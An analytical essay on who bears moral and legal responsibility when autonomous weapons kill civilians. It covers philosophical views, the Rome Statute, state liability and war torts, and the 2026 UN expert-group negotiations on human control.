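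Schieman thinks a weapon without moral understanding poses a similar problem for its commander, who has to know its limits and keep it within them. His example is the US Navy's Captor, an undersea mine that released a torpedo when its sensors detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. Its designers could not rule out an attack on a civilian ship, but the commanders who decided where and when to lay the mine were responsible for keeping that risk low.

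Green's officers, however, had plenty of warning. His case explains why a negligent commander is to blame, but not why a careful one should be when her weapon fails without warning. Schieman answers the charge of unfairness with "so much the worse for fairness", because only commanders can set the conditions for lawful killing. That is a reason to blame a commander who sets those conditions badly, but not one who sets them well. Schieman himself judges commanders by what they should have known.

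### The machine

Sparrow argues that docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would not be punishment unless the robot could suffer, and in such a way that people would feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Such a robot would be a moral person. Its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, so sending it in a soldier's place would not spare a life that matters morally. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the difficulty of punishing robots the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

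The fourth premise holds for present weapons. Miller adds that an AI system has no consciousness or intentions, so it cannot be guilty of a crime. Dismantling a munition would not punish it, and munitions are usually destroyed when they hit something.

### Sharing responsibility, and volunteering for it

People can be responsible together, but Sparrow considers the candidates one at a time. In one of Miller's examples, a soldier sees a man digging and suspects he is burying a bomb. A drone crew study pictures of the man from several angles and decide the soldier is right. Their commander orders a strike, and an operator fires. Each does one part and relies on the others to do theirs, and they share the aim of killing the man if and only if he is laying a bomb. Miller holds each responsible for her own part and, jointly with the others, for the death. If the man had been laying a water pipe,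 an analyst in the crew could not excuse herself by saying she had only looked at pictures.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also rejects Sparrow's conclusion, and looks for responsibility in the military chain of command.

Now suppose that software analyses the pictures. Miller doubts that machines can share an end with anyone and denies that they can be morally responsible, so the remaining people must answer for the death. This is reasonable for those who chose the software and relied on it, but less so for people far from the strike. Reporters found Nvidia minicomputers in drones like those sent to Zaporizhzhia, but a company that makes general-purpose computers does not share an end with the crew who launched the drones. Miller also distinguishes being responsible from being blameworthy. A crew can share responsibility for a death even if none of them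 did wrong, and then there is still nobody to blame.

His most useful proposal is that institutions can create new responsibilities. Suppose an army makes one officer answerable for the accuracy of its target-recognition software and gives her the power to withdraw it. She then has a duty to look for errors, and the army can blame her if she doesn't.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. But they think a person of sufficiently high standing could simply accept responsibility for whatever the machines do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A general might sign an agreement to this effect when she takes command of a unit that flies autonomous munitions.

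People sometimes take responsibility without having done anything wrong. A woman whose dog knocks over a neighbour's fence will usually apologise and pay for it, even if she had shut the dog in and a storm blew the gate open. A general can likewise promise to explain each death, arrange compensation and resign if there are too many. This promise gives relatives of the dead someone to turn to and the general a strong reason to ask about test results.

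But a general cannot make herself guilty by signing an agreement to take the blame. If she did nothing wrong, punishing her for a death would be unjust even with her consent. The agreement could also shield people who are at fault, such as a minister who bought a badly tested weapon.

### Four gaps

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that there are four responsibility gaps with different causes, which talk of a single gap mixes up. The attack on the harvester can illustrate all four.

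There is a culpability gap when nobody deserves blame for a harm. Better design and assigned roles can narrow it. Tests that uncover the effect of snow make the next such death foreseeable, and an officer who has a duty to act on the tests is negligent if she ignores them. But neither closes the gap completely, because a weapon can still kill someone after everyone has taken proper care. It would be wrong to close it by blaming an innocent person.

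The moral accountability gap means that the people involved cannot explain, to themselves or to one another, why the system did what it did. The commander may want to tell the farmer's widow what happened but be able to say only that the score was 0.94. Appointing someone to give explanations does not help if nobody has one. The main remedy is better design, such as a recorder that saves the camera picture and a network that engineers can interpret. These measures can reduce the gap but cannot yet close it for large networks.

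The public accountability gap means that citizens cannot get an explanation from the public bodies that act in their name. Assigned roles matter more than design here, because an army can keep even a perfect recording secret. An investigator who is independent of the army, has access to its records and must publish her findings could largely close the gap. Design helps by ensuring that there are records to examine.

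The active responsibility gap arises before any harm occurs, when the people who design and use a system are not aware enough of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. An engineer may see her job as improving a score on a set of pictures, without asking what the munition will do over a farm. Training and clearly assigned duties can close much of this gap if people also have the power to act on them. A tester who must report failures but cannot delay a delivery, for example, cannot fulfil her duty to prevent harm.

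Nathan Wood's taxonomy, in *Autonomous weapon systems and responsibility gaps* (2023), classifies weapons instead of gaps. He complains that critics treat autonomous weapons as one class, although the usual definitions cover very different machines. He argues that when critics look at specific systems, they can clearly locate responsibility in virtually every case. The Harpy fits this well, since whoever sends it into a city without checking for radars on hospital roofs is responsible for the result. Wood's approach helps correct arguments about imaginary machines. But the person in the position of responsibility may not be at fault, and is less likely to be at fault if the weapon uses a learned network.

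### A careless deployment

Suppose a commander hasn't read the test report, which covers only desert, and launches the camera-guided munition over a snowy valley, where it kills a farmer in his harvester.

The commander is to blame under nearly every position. Simpson and Müller would blame her for using the weapon outside its limits. Schieman would blame her for failing in a commander's basic duty to know what her weapon can do. Miller would also blame anyone else who knew about the danger and let the launch go ahead. Sparrow's argument does not excuse her, because the munition is merely unpredictable and so comparable to artillery. Matthias's argument does not excuse her either. She could not have predicted this particular attack, but she could easily have learned that nobody knew how the munition would behave over snow. The responsibility problem is solved in this case, as long as someone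 kept the report and a record of the launch.

### Many small contributions

In the second case, ten teams work on a munition. One labels the training pictures, another sets the threshold for an attack, a third prepares the maps, and so on. The army allows each team to leave a risk of 1 in 1,000 that its part of the work will lead to an attack on a civilian vehicle during a mission. Every team stays within its limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such error is:

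1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

That is about 1 in 100, but the army had meant to accept no more than 1 in 200. The munition then kills a bus driver, and no individual has broken a rule.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that the more complex a system is, the harder it becomes to assign responsibility when something goes wrong. Investigators may fail to find the person at fault among hundreds of contributors, but in this case they could trace every step and still find no one who did their job badly. Joint responsibility helps only a little. The ten teams may share the aim of building an accurate munition, but it would be harsh to blame a picture labeller for a total she was never told.

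The failure happened because nobody had the job of adding up the risks. The leaders who divided the work should have seen the need for this, so they probably deserve some blame. The army can fix this by making one person responsible for the total risk and giving her the power to stop delivery. If the total is too high again and she approves it, she is at fault. Assigning this role can solve the problem for future weapons, but it cannot make anyone culpable for a death that has already happened.

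### A careful deployment and a freak error

In the third case, everyone is careful. The munition has a long, clean test record over both snow and bare ground. The commander confines the search to a small area with few vehicles, where the risk of a wrong attack is at most about 0.3%. She judges that destroying the radar is worth that risk. Low sunlight then hits a beekeeper's van at an unusual angle, the network gives the van a score of 0.91, and the munition kills the beekeeper.

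Nobody deserves blame for this death. Simpson and Müller would agree if the munition was safer for civilians than the alternatives and as safe as its makers could reasonably build it. Schieman's standard gives the same result, because there was nothing more the commander should have known. Sparrow could also accept the death as an accident if such deaths were rare. The commander and the army still have to answer for taking the risk, and a general who had signed a blank check would have to meet the family. But any measure that made someone guilty of the death would be unjust.

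An ordinary missile can kill someone in the same way. Suppose a fin breaks off because of a crack that no inspection could have found, and the missile hits the beekeeper instead of an enemy bunker. The commander knew that a few missiles in every thousand fail, and accepted that risk for a good reason. I see no reason to blame one of the two commanders more than the other.

The munition killed the beekeeper because it applied a rule to a picture and got the wrong result, which is closer to a missile's broken fin than to a decision. The munition did select the beekeeper as a target, whereas the missile merely missed. That difference would matter for the aircraft in Sparrow's example, which kills surrendering soldiers for a reason, but the munition had no reason to kill the beekeeper in particular.

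The two accidents differ more in what happens afterwards. Engineers can examine the broken fin, find the crack and check every other missile for the same defect. With the munition, they may be unable to say which features of the picture raised the score, and hundreds of other munitions may run the same software. The family of the man killed by the missile can learn why he died, but the beekeeper's family may not. The army must also decide whether to keep using the munition. If the commander launches another under the same low sun the next day, before anyone has found the cause, she can no longer claim that a second death surprised her.

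## Responsibility: what international law can assign

International law has three separate ways to assign responsibility for a death. A court can convict a person of a war crime she committed herself, or convict a superior who failed to prevent or punish the crimes of her subordinates. A commander may still deserve blame for a death without having committed a crime. The third way is to hold a state responsible for breaking its obligations, and the state may owe compensation even if nobody was at fault.

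One case can test all three. Two states are at war, and a commander sends a loitering munition to attack troop carriers along ten kilometres of road. Jamming cuts the link, as she expected. The munition's network gives a civilian bus a score of 0.93 for "troop carrier", above the 0.90 needed for an attack, and the munition destroys the bus, killing 19 passengers. In tests it had attacked one in every 50 buses it passed, and about five buses were likely to use the road during the search. If the risks were independent, the chance of an attack on at least one bus was:

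1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10

### The commander's own crime

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. A prosecutor would have to prove that:

- the commander directed an attack;
- its object was civilians who were taking no direct part in the fighting;
- she intended civilians to be its object;
- she acted in connection with an armed conflict and knew the facts that made it one.

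The case fails on the third element. The first and last are easy to prove here, and the second is arguable because the munition struck civilians but the commander had sent it against troop carriers.

Article 30 of the Statute sets intent and knowledge as the general mental standard. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means being aware that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in that way. The commander meant to launch the munition, but she did not mean to kill bus passengers, and being aware of a 10% chance that this would happen is far from being aware that it will. The legal blog Rethinking SLIC adds that this standard excludes *dolus eventualis*, which means going ahead while conscious that one's act is likely to cause the harm.

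Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that unpredictability makes the prosecutor's task harder. When a commander can foresee less about her weapon, a prosecutor can prove less about what she knew.

Her general may have known more. If he approved 100 such missions, he could expect the munitions to attack about ten buses. He was practically certain that they would hit at least one, since the chance that they would attack none was about 1 in 24,000. But he could reply that he never made buses the object of any attack, just as a general who orders a year of shelling does not aim at houses, though he knows that some shells will land on them. The reply would be less convincing if he had refused an easy correction to the software.

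Carelessness can still serve as evidence of intent. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, notes that the treaties do not make failing to take precautions a war crime in itself, but that a court could consider it when deciding whether a commander meant to target civilians. If she had chosen the hour when buses were fullest and turned down a reconnaissance flight, judges might doubt that she meant to hit troop carriers.

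Suppose instead that the link had held and an operator had watched the munition turn towards the bus without pressing the abort button. The law of war requires attackers to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The law is unsettled on whether failing to act is also a war crime. Bo and colleagues report that the states negotiating the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions and left it out. This gap matters more for autonomous weapons than for rifles because an autonomous weapon can carry out an attack while its operator does nothing.

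### What recklessness would change

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions has its own list of war crimes, which national courts can apply. For these crimes, the accused must have acted "wilfully" and the attack must have caused death or serious injury. In *War Torts*, the legal scholar Crootof (2016) writes that "wilfully" usually covers recklessness as well as intent. She defines recklessness as knowingly risking the harm, and negligence as failing to guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Bo and colleagues treat it as an open question whether recklessness is enough for a war crime.

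The answer would decide some versions of the bus case:

| What the commander knew | Intent and knowledge required | Recklessness enough | Negligence enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wanted the munition to hit buses | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| It attacked nearly every bus, and buses were coming | Probably guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| There was a 10% risk, which she took for little military gain | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty |
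| Nothing, because she had not read the test report | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty |
| Nothing, because no test had revealed the fault | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

A recklessness standard would therefore apply to the commander who read the report and launched anyway without a good reason. It would not make every known risk criminal, since a commander may accept some risk to civilians for an important target. But it would make an officer who avoids reading reports safer from prosecution than one who reads them. Courts could limit this problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

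A negligence standard would also cover the careless officer, and a few states, including the Netherlands, already allow prosecutions for negligent war crimes. Crootof opposes making this the general rule, arguing that fatal accidents are so common in war that nearly every commander would become a war criminal, and prosecutors would either choose cases for political reasons or bring none. Crootof also argues that prosecutors could not easily justify charging an officer for carelessness with an autonomous munition but not for equal carelessness with a howitzer. The objection about unequal treatment is persuasive. The objection about common accidents is weaker against a rule limited to gross carelessness, such as sending a weapon over a bus route without opening its test report.

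### Command responsibility

Justice in Conflict traces modern command responsibility to the 1945 trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose Japanese troops had committed atrocities in the Philippines. Article 28 of the Rome Statute now makes a military commander liable if:

1. forces under her effective command and control committed crimes that the court can try;
2. the crimes resulted from her failure to control those forces properly;
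3. she knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crimes or about to;
4. she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them for prosecution.

The case against the commander fails on the first element, even though "should have known" is a lower standard than Article 30 sets and could cover the unread report. *Mind the Gap* (Human Rights Watch, 2015) argues that a robot cannot have the mental state that a crime requires, so there is no subordinate's crime for which the commander could be responsible. Control is also doubtful. *Rethinking SLIC* explains that a commander can fail to exercise control properly only if she had effective control to begin with, and the jamming had ended hers. The duty to punish also makes little sense, because a munition cannot be punished.

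Article 28 still applies to the people who use the weapon and their commanders. If a captain deliberately sends munitions against buses, and his colonel finds out and does nothing, the captain has committed a crime and the colonel may be liable for it. The doctrine fails only when lawyers treat the machine, rather than the captain, as the colonel's subordinate.

### The reply that the attack is the commander's own

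In a 2014 article that Crootof cites, Marco Sassòli, a scholar of the law of war, argued that holding a commander responsible for an autonomous weapon is closer to direct responsibility than to command responsibility. An officer who fires a missile can be held responsible for the attack she carried out. She is not the missile's superior, and her responsibility does not depend on a failure to supervise it.

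Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines the theories under which a strike by a highly intelligent weapon might count as the weapon's own act. There is little reason to view the munition's strike in the bus case this way, because the commander was the last person to decide that anything should be attacked.

Sassòli's reply is therefore right about whose attack it was, but it means the prosecutor must again prove intent and knowledge under Article 30. She now has a defendant but can no longer use the "should have known" standard that made Article 28 attractive. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator on unlawful killings, added a condition, also cited by Crootof, that commanders must understand the weapon's programming well enough to deserve criminal liability. Telling a commander plainly how often the weapon attacks buses would largely meet that condition, even if the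 commander could not read the code.

### The state

Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that breaches one of its international obligations and is attributable to it. The commander's conduct is easy to attribute, because the commander belongs to the army and an army is an organ of its state. A private software company's conduct is attributable to the state only in certain cases, for example if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

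The claimant does not have to find a guilty individual. The articles themselves do not require fault, and they treat the state as one body that acts through many people. If ten teams each leave a small, permitted risk in a munition and nobody adds the risks up, no team member has committed a crime, but the state may still have broken its duty to take precautions. Boutin stresses in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that state and individual responsibility operate side by side, so a claim against the state doesn't protect a guilty officer.

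A state's responsibility can still depend on fault if the rule it is said to have broken requires fault. Protocol I provides that civilians "shall not be the object of attack", and some lawyers read this as covering only deliberate attacks. The United States told the UN expert group on autonomous weapons that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of IHL [international humanitarian law] as such". Switzerland holds that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm even when a malfunction caused them.

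The disagreement matters less in the bus case than it appears, because the duty to take precautions applies even when attackers do not intend to hit civilians. One common test of whether attackers took enough care is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. A reasonable commander who knew that the error rate was one bus in 50 would probably have looked at the road first or waited until the buses had stopped running. If so, the state broke the law even though the commander committed no crime under the Rome Statute. If the army had done everything feasible and no test had shown the fault, the state would owe nothing under the American position.

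States have accepted that they remain responsible for the AI they deploy in a conflict, and Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) notes that the UN's work on autonomous weapons reaffirms this. The principle determines who would have to answer for destroying the bus, but not whether destroying it breached international law.

### What the families could obtain

A state that has committed a breach must stop it, give assurances against repetition where circumstances call for them, and make full reparation. The families of the 19 passengers would face several obstacles before they received any money.

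The first is evidence, because the munition destroyed itself and the army that launched it holds the test report, the orders and any recording. Even with the recording, investigators may not be able to explain why the network scored the bus at 0.93.

The families also have nowhere to bring the claim. Only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice, and both must have accepted its jurisdiction. The families would have to persuade their own government to sue. In a civil war, that government might be the one that launched the munition.

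If they sue in their own country's courts, their claim will probably be blocked by state immunity, the rule that one state's courts generally may not try another state. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing claims over crimes that German forces committed during the Second World War. The gravity of those crimes made no difference, so a claim over a mistaken attack on a bus is unlikely to succeed. They could still sue in the attacking state's own courts if its law lets foreigners sue over combat.

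One such claim arose after the Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988. In 1989 Iran sued the United States, which contested the court's jurisdiction. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting fault. Crootof writes that the ship's Aegis combat system had labelled the airliner a fighter, whereas Kahn and colleagues hold that the system was right and the crew were wrong. The families were paid without a court deciding whether the system or the crew had erred, but they waited eight years and needed a government willing to sue.

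### War torts

Crootof concludes from the settlement that states might accept liability more readily if it came without criminal guilt, as it does in tort law, the part of domestic law under which people claim compensation for injuries. The United States had offered compensation soon after the shootdown, and resisted mainly the accusation of a crime. In 2016 Crootof proposed the category of "war torts", serious violations of the law of war that give rise to state responsibility, whether or not anyone has also committed a war crime.

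She wants states to be strictly liable for autonomous weapons, meaning that a state would pay for the harm they cause even if it had taken reasonable care. She gives three main reasons. Victims could almost never prove which programmer or officer had been careless. The weapons are dangerous even when handled carefully, like the explosives and wild animals to which domestic courts already apply strict liability. And having to pay for every mistake would give a state a reason to ask whether it needed to launch so many munitions, which paying only for carelessness does not. The state could reduce its payment only by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

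The proposal would suit the families of the bus passengers, but it requires a war tort to be a serious violation of the law of war. If the Americans are right that a true accident is not a violation, the state could avoid paying in the very case that strict liability is meant to cover. To prevent this, states would have to agree that hitting a civilian bus counts as a serious violation, whatever the cause.

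Limiting the scheme to autonomous weapons could also push armies towards weapons that kill more civilians. Suppose that 100 attacks would kill two civilians if carried out with autonomous munitions and six if carried out with artillery. If the state must pay $200,000 for each death, but only when an autonomous weapon caused it, it would pay $400,000 for using the munitions and nothing for using artillery. Crootof presents the scheme for autonomous weapons as a test case that states could later extend, and this incentive is a good reason to extend it quickly.

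Getting states to agree is the larger difficulty. They have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border environmental damage, but few have entered into force. Voluntary payment has a better record. The United States paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and spring 2007. But a state that pays voluntarily can also refuse to pay, and it does not have to explain what went wrong.

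### Procedural fixes

Article 36 of Protocol I obliges states to determine, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A good review before the attack on the bus could have found the error rate and forbidden the munition's use on roads open to buses. It would also have left written proof of what the army knew. But the duty binds only parties to the Protocol, and Bo and colleagues found few, if any, agreed standards for carrying it out. States need not publish the results, and nobody monitors whether they do the reviews properly. A weapon that goes on learning would need repeated reviews, but it is unclear how large a change should trigger a new one. Reviews reduce the problem if the army records the error rates and passes them to commanders.

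Event logs would help investigators find out what happened. For the bus, a useful log would contain the commander's orders, the software version, the attack threshold, the time the link failed, the camera image and the score. The munition cannot transmit the last two through jamming, so it would need a recorder that survives the explosion. The rest can be stored at the control station. Those records may matter more in a criminal trial, because guilt depends on what the commander knew rather than why the network made its mistake.

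*Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability* (Boulanin and Bo, 2023) goes further, arguing that any prohibition should cover weapons whose design prevents people from tracing the cause of an incident, possibly including those with unexplainable learning algorithms. Read strictly, this would rule out most weapons that use large neural networks. A state could reasonably start with the less drastic requirement that it be able to reconstruct every human decision behind an attack.

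Naming one accountable commander prevents officers from each passing responsibility to another. Lawyers disagree about whether the law requires this. Some think one person must make all the legal judgements behind an attack, while others think a group can share them. Boulanin and Bo want states to write out who must do what, and when. In the bus case, this might give one officer the duty to check the error rate against expected traffic. If she didn't, that would be easy to prove, and the army could discipline her. But giving her the duty would not show that she had the intent the Rome Statute requires.

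States already have a duty to search for people suspected of the gravest war crimes and to suppress other violations. But an army can avoid a serious inquiry by deciding at the outset that a strike on a bus was an accident. A better rule would require an investigation whenever an autonomous weapon hits a civilian object. The army would have to secure the logs at once and stop using other munitions that run the same software until someone has looked for the fault. It would still be investigating itself unless outsiders had access to its records.

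Developers are nearly beyond the reach of international criminal law. Under the Rome Statute, someone who assists a crime must do so for the purpose of facilitating it, and a programmer who wanted the munition to find troop carriers had no such purpose. Rethinking SLIC adds that a war crime must be connected with an armed conflict, and she may have finished her work in peacetime. Rethinking SLIC argues that tort law is more promising because it does not require a guilty mind. A manufacturer that hid the bus errors would be an obvious defendant. In the United States, however, a contractor has a defence if it built equipment to reasonably precise government specifications and warned of the dangers it knew about. Developer liability can therefore deter concealment, but it offers little to the families if the army knew the error rate and bought the munition anyway.

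### What autonomy adds to the gap

Much of this gap would exist without autonomy. If a helicopter gunner had honestly mistaken the bus for a troop carrier, he too would have lacked the intent to attack civilians, and the families would have faced the same immunity and the same closed courts. A ban on autonomous weapons would not close the gap that *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) describes in the law of war as a whole, where no one is liable for harm that is unintended and lawful, however many civilians are killed.

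The one difference in the helicopter case is that investigators can ask the gunner what he saw, compare his answer with the gun-camera film, and decide whether to believe him. If he noticed children at the windows and fired anyway, he is guilty. Nobody looked at the bus before the munition struck it, so a court has no belief about the bus to examine. As a result, no one may be guilty of a crime when a munition carries out an attack that would have been criminal if a soldier had made it with the same picture in front of him.

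The same difficulty affects the rule on doubt. Protocol I requires attackers who are unsure whether someone is a civilian to presume that he is, although not every state accepts that this rule binds all states. A gunner applies the rule to the vehicle in his sights, but whoever set the munition's threshold at 0.90 decided, perhaps years before the war and without a lawyer present, how much doubt to tolerate for every vehicle it would pass.

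An army can reduce this part of the problem by requiring the commander to approve the threshold before each mission, after seeing the tested error rate for buses and an estimate of how many will be on the road. A court could then examine a decision made by a person who knew the risk. If that risk was 10%, she would probably still be acquitted under the Rome Statute, but the state could no longer claim that nobody had foreseen it.

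## Rules that states have adopted or proposed

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so only a state's own laws or military orders can require a commander to approve the attack threshold before each mission. Since 2014 states have discussed common rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

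### The UN expert group's text

A group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) drafted elements of a possible agreement from 2024 to 2026 and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The group worked from a "rolling text" that its chair kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has five parts.

The first part describes the weapons as those that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair explained at the final session that a revised description applies to systems based on what they can do, regardless of what their designers intended. It covers a munition that attacks any radar it finds, because the software selects the individual radar. It apparently does not cover a munition sent against a particular formation that planners have already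 identified.

The second part confirms that the law of war applies and that its obligations fall on states and people, not machines. The third part prohibits any use of these weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires, which addresses predictability. It adds that states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" through five measures:

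- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations (authority and responsibility);
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks (predictability);
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including by learning during the mission (predictability);
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself (authority);
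- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects (predictability).

The "and/or" in the fourth measure creates a loophole, because a munition that destroys itself after an hour would comply even if nobody could reach it during that hour.

Under the fourth part, which is mainly about understanding, states should review new weapons and significant modifications, test weapons realistically, train their users, and counter automation bias "as much as possible". The fifth part, on responsibility, bars states from transferring accountability to machines and requires internal procedures for investigating possible violations. It also recommends understandable interfaces.

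The final report covers the same subjects but is weaker. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for cuts to widely supported provisions. The final report no longer refers to design and development or to ethical considerations, and it no longer contains the words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability". The December draft already lacked those four words, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes that some participants had complained about missing language of this kind. Either a later draft restored the words, or Human Rights Watch is comparing the final report with a draft from before December.

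### Four other texts

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that keeps the group's elements and adds two rules. In a summary of its August 2026 working paper, it recommends banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and limiting targets to "military objectives by nature" (ICRC, 2026). A tank meets that definition, but a farmhouse is a military objective only while soldiers are using it, and may be a home again by the time the munition arrives. A person's status can change even faster. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports the ICRC's point that a fighter who surrenders gains protection within seconds, and that recognising surrender may require understanding a gesture in its context.

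The Red Cross also wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. In its 2021 position, it defined these as weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It wants limits on targets, area and duration for all other autonomous weapons, and an effective way to disable them.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made a proposal for the November 2026 review conference. According to Al Bayan, they asked states to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit certain categories of autonomous weapon, restrict the development and use of others, and keep humans responsible for the use of force. States would have worked out the detailed rules in the negotiations.

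Directive 3000.09 binds only the US Defense Department, which issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised guns that defend crewed ships are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need. A weapon must finish its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further instructions. The directive also requires realistic testing, training, and an interface that trained operators can easily understand and use to switch functions off.

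The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It is not legally binding and covers all military AI, not only weapons. States that endorse it agree to test systems for well-defined uses, train users to recognise automation bias, keep documentation that their own defence personnel can audit, and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

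| Text | Authority | Understanding | Predictability | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group, December 2025 | Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction | Testing, training, interfaces | Ban if effects cannot be anticipated and limited; operating limits | Stays with humans; internal investigations |
| Red Cross | Effective way to disable the weapon; no attacks on people | Part of its ban on unpredictable weapons | Ban on unpredictable weapons; military objectives by nature only | Keeps the group's elements |
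| Seven countries | Human control as a general aim | Left to negotiation | Bans and limits by category | Stays with humans |
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior approval; means of deactivation | Training; readable interface | Realistic tests; limits of time and area | Duty of care on those who authorise or operate the weapon |
| Political Declaration | Ability to deactivate | Training; auditable documentation | Tests for well-defined uses | Responsible human chain of command |

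### Why understanding is the weakest column

Every text provides for some form of authority over the weapon, and two would ban weapons with unpredictable effects. Most of the provisions on understanding are duties to train people, and no text sets a standard for what they must know afterwards. An army could meet the December draft's clause on automation bias by giving one lecture. The draft does not require it to find out how many of the machine's errors its crews catch, or to limit how many targets an officer approves in a shift.

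The cuts of September 2026 weakened this column by removing the words "explainability" and "traceability". When the group's chair presented the final report, he told states that its measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That may be enough for a commander, but it does little for an investigator who has to find out why a network gave a bus a high score. Explainability and traceability would have helped her do that.

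In its March 2026 statement *Box IV*, Stop Killer Robots objected that the draft presents testing and training as separate from states' legal obligations, and asked for the phrase that separates them to be deleted. Making the measures binding would help, but a state could meet a binding duty to train people just by holding a course. A clause requiring each crew to catch a set share of deliberately planted errors would require the training to produce a measurable result.

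### Control or judgement

Campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control", while the US directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Control suggests some influence over what the weapon does, but judgement is a decision that a commander can finish making before launch. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, the United States explained that "appropriate" varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement does not require manual control.

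Meaningful control and the American wording both permit many of the same weapons, such as a ship's gun that a crew watches over open sea, or a loitering munition whose operator sees each proposed target and has time to reject it. They can differ on a munition that will search 400 square kilometres for an hour while jamming keeps it out of contact. If meaningful control includes the power to stop an attack, an army may not launch this munition. The American wording allows the launch if senior officials have approved the weapon and the commander judges that its tested performance and the limits she has set make the attack lawful. Some advocates of meaningful control, such as Horowitz and Scharre, might also permit it, because they do not insist on the power to stop an attack after launch.

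The experts argued over the same point when deciding the word order of their own text. The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that many delegations moved from "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment" during the final session. Israel's delegate said that the old phrase encouraged people to read it as ongoing control over the weapon, whereas humans can exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate it. The British delegate added that some controls need not be human, as long as humans use their judgement to apply the law. Bangladesh's delegate feared that accepting "indirect" control would reduce the human role to a procedure.

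One proposal would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate called this impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. The objection holds for a single interception, but not for a munition that circles for an hour with a working communications link. A rule could require that people be able to intervene whenever there is time.

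The Red Cross took a position between the two camps. Its delegate told the group that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. On this view, an army might launch the jammed munition into a small, empty area but not over a town. The Red Cross nevertheless regards the measures in the text, including limits on the operation and a way to deactivate the weapon, as a minimum that always applies. Canada's delegate regarded them as neither obligatory nor cumulative, so a state could choose among them according to the circumstances. This disagreement matters more than the choice between "control" and "judgement", because on Canada's reading an army could leave out the way to deactivate the weapon whenever it considered its other precautions sufficient.

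### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's members meet every five years to review it. When they met in Geneva on 16 November 2026, Russia objected to the agenda. Al Bayan reports that Russia wanted the European Union and other observers to speak only in one session at the end of the week. The president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, suspended the opening session, and some formal meetings were cancelled because of later procedural objections. Thöni announced an agreement shortly after 4 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November.

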